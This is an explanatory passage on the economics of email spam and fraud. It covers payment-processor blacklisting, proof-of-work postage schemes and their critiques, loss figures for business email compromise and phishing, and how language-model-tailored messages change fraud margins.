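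Three banks handled payments for over 95% of the spam-advertised goods in the study. The shops could easily replace everything else. A new domain often cost less than a dollar and a new server as little as $30 a month, but a new merchant account took days or weeks to set up. Levchenko and colleagues proposed that American card issuers refuse certain kinds of payment to banks on a blacklist. Investigators could use test purchases to update the blacklist faster than the shops could find new banks. The researchers preferred this to pressuring the shops' banks directly, which would be slow and might fail because the sales could be legal in the banks' countries. They still expected the blacklist to face political difficulties.

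Trademark owners soon tried something similar by placing test orders and complaining to the card networks, which could fine the banks involved. *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) followed the effects through 676 attempted orders from 40 affiliate programs, which run the shops and pay spammers a commission. Banks also hold back part of a risky merchant's income, commonly 10% for three to six months, so a program that loses its account can lose that money too.

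The approach worked best against counterfeit software. In late 2011 a large software company began to complain systematically, and card sales of counterfeit copies collapsed. The failure of a Latvian bank at about the same time probably contributed. Drug sellers faced less careful complaints and survived better. Some programs closed and others turned to riskier ways of taking payment, but several of the largest had already switched from one bank in Azerbaijan to another, and they later moved to a third. The survivors also learned to recognize test buyers, which made it harder for investigators to identify their banks.

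Google (2015) later listed disrupting payments to drug and software shops advertised through spam among the successes of academic research on online crime. The method requires persistence, though, and works only against sellers who need card payments.

### Charging for each message

Raising the cost of sending spam could also make it unprofitable. At one cent per message, sending the spam that led to Storm's 28 sales would have cost about $3.5 million. But honest senders would pay too, and *“Proof-of-Work” Proves Not To Work* (Laurie and Clayton, 2004) puts the total at $91 billion a year.

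In 1992, Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed that senders perform a computation instead of paying money, an idea now called proof-of-work. In Hashcash, the best-known version, the sender's computer combines the recipient's address, the time and a number, and puts them through a scrambling function. It keeps changing the number until the result starts with enough zeros. Each additional binary zero required doubles the average number of attempts, but the recipient can check the answer with one calculation.

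The difficulty is deciding how much work to require. In their paper, Laurie and Clayton calculated this in two ways:

1. A spammer who buys his own computers spends about $1 a day on each, and might want another $1 for his trouble. If advertisers pay 0.1 cents per message, as they once did, he needs to send 2,000 messages a day from each computer. To stop him, each message must take at least 43 seconds of work.
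2. A spammer may use hijacked computers instead. People sent about 25 billion legitimate messages a day, so keeping spam to 1% of that number means allowing 250 million. If spammers control a million computers, each must be limited to 250 messages a day, which requires 346 seconds of work per message.

The average computer sent about 60 legitimate messages a day, not counting mailing lists, which the scheme would have to exempt. A limit of 250 is only about four times that average, and at a large British internet provider, 1.56% of customers sent more than four times the average in a day. Many people turn on their computers only shortly before they send mail, and about 13% of customers would have run into the equivalent hourly limit.

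*Spamalytics* later weakened Laurie and Clayton's first calculation, which assumed one sale per 33,000 messages. Storm's pharmacy campaign made one per 12 million. At that campaign's income per message, requiring even 0.7 seconds of computation per message would have made it unprofitable on computers costing $1 a day. This requirement doesn't help against spam sent from hijacked computers, which Levchenko and colleagues reported were on sale for as little as $5 per thousand.

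*When Proof of Work Works* (Liu and Camp, 2006) suggested basing the amount of work required for each message on the sender's record. In its simulation, a sender normally does 10 seconds of work per message, but after a filter flags one of the sender's messages as spam, each of the next 14 takes 350 seconds. If the filter catches 99% of spam and wrongly flags 1% of legitimate mail, spammers average 349 seconds per message and honest senders average 52.

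This scheme can work even when a lot of spam gets past the filter. A spammer who gets 90% of his messages through still averages about 270 seconds of computing per message, because a single detection increases the time required for each of the next 14. New addresses also start at the higher rate, so he can't avoid it by switching to an unknown computer. But he can hijack a computer with a good record and use it until the filter detects the spam. In *Another try at proof-of-work e-postage* (2006), a response to an earlier version of the proposal, the blogger John Levine objected that proof-of-work fails on an internet full of hijacked machines.

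Gardner-Stephen's *Escalating The War On SPAM Through Practical PoW Exchange* proposed requiring proof of work only for messages that look like spam. An honest sender whose message the filter misjudged could still get it delivered by doing the work. But a spammer who disguised a message well enough would not have to do any work, so the scheme still depends on the filter to recognize spam.

Clayton remained unconvinced in 2018, arguing in a message that spammers have more computers than honest senders, so requiring proof of work would only drive out spam with low profit margins (quoted in Horsfall, 2018, *Proof of Work is the worst way to do a BlockChain*).

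### When one victim pays for the campaign

Fraud can have very high margins. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026), based on complaints to its Internet Crime Complaint Center, ranks business email compromise second to investment fraud by total losses. SecureWorld gives the 2025 losses from business email compromise as $3.046 billion. If the website Trendflows is right that there were 24,768 complaints, the average loss per complaint was about $123,000.

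At the old price of $80 per million, that would pay for 1.5 billion messages. A pharmacy spammer earning $49 per sale would need one sale for every 600,000 messages to cover the same price. The comparison somewhat overstates the fraudster's earnings, because he may have to pay accomplices and banks sometimes recover the money. Many of these frauds also target a single company, so they aren't spam.

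Ordinary phishing brings in less per victim. Reported losses exceeded $215 million in 2025, according to KnowBe4 (2026), and Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026) counts 191,561 complaints about phishing or spoofing. The average loss was about $1,100 per complaint, enough to pay for 14 million messages at the old price.

Language models let fraudsters combine the high margins of targeted fraud with the volume of spam. Suppose a tailored message costs 10 cents, far more than the 0.17 cents for a simple rewrite, and each successful fraud brings in $50,000. The campaign then breaks even with one victim per 500,000 messages sent. If a filter lets through 0.1% of them, one reader in 500 has to fall for the fraud. If it lets through 0.01%, one in 50 has to.

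A better filter could hurt this fraudster more than a pill seller, because only a limited number of people can approve a large payment. Once he has written to all of them, he can't make up for blocked messages by sending ten times as many. But tailoring his messages makes them harder for the filter to recognize.

It is hard to tell how much AI has already added to the losses. KnowBe4 reports that AI-assisted business email compromise cost victims more than $30 million in 2025, about 1% of all losses from that crime. Victims often can't tell whether a machine wrote the message, so the true share could be much higher. Losses from all online crime rose from $16.6 billion in 2024 to $20.877 billion in 2025, according to SecurityWeek, but these totals include crimes that didn't involve email. CyberScoop's *Cybercrime losses jumped 26% to $20.9 billion in 2025* adds that an unknown number of victims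 never report what happened.

Cutting off card payments does little against business email compromise, where victims typically wire the money, or cryptocurrency investment fraud, which doesn't need a merchant account. Cryptocurrency investment fraud cost $7.2 billion in 2025, according to SecureWorld. In both cases, investigators have to find and freeze the money after each fraud, instead of closing one account that serves thousands of customers.

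Legal action, such as Google's 2026 lawsuit over scam text messages, can add to a spam group's costs, but the added cost doesn't rise with each message the group sends. If a group makes $5 million a year and has a 1% chance of losing it all in court, its expected loss is $50,000 a year, which it could recover with one successful fraud.
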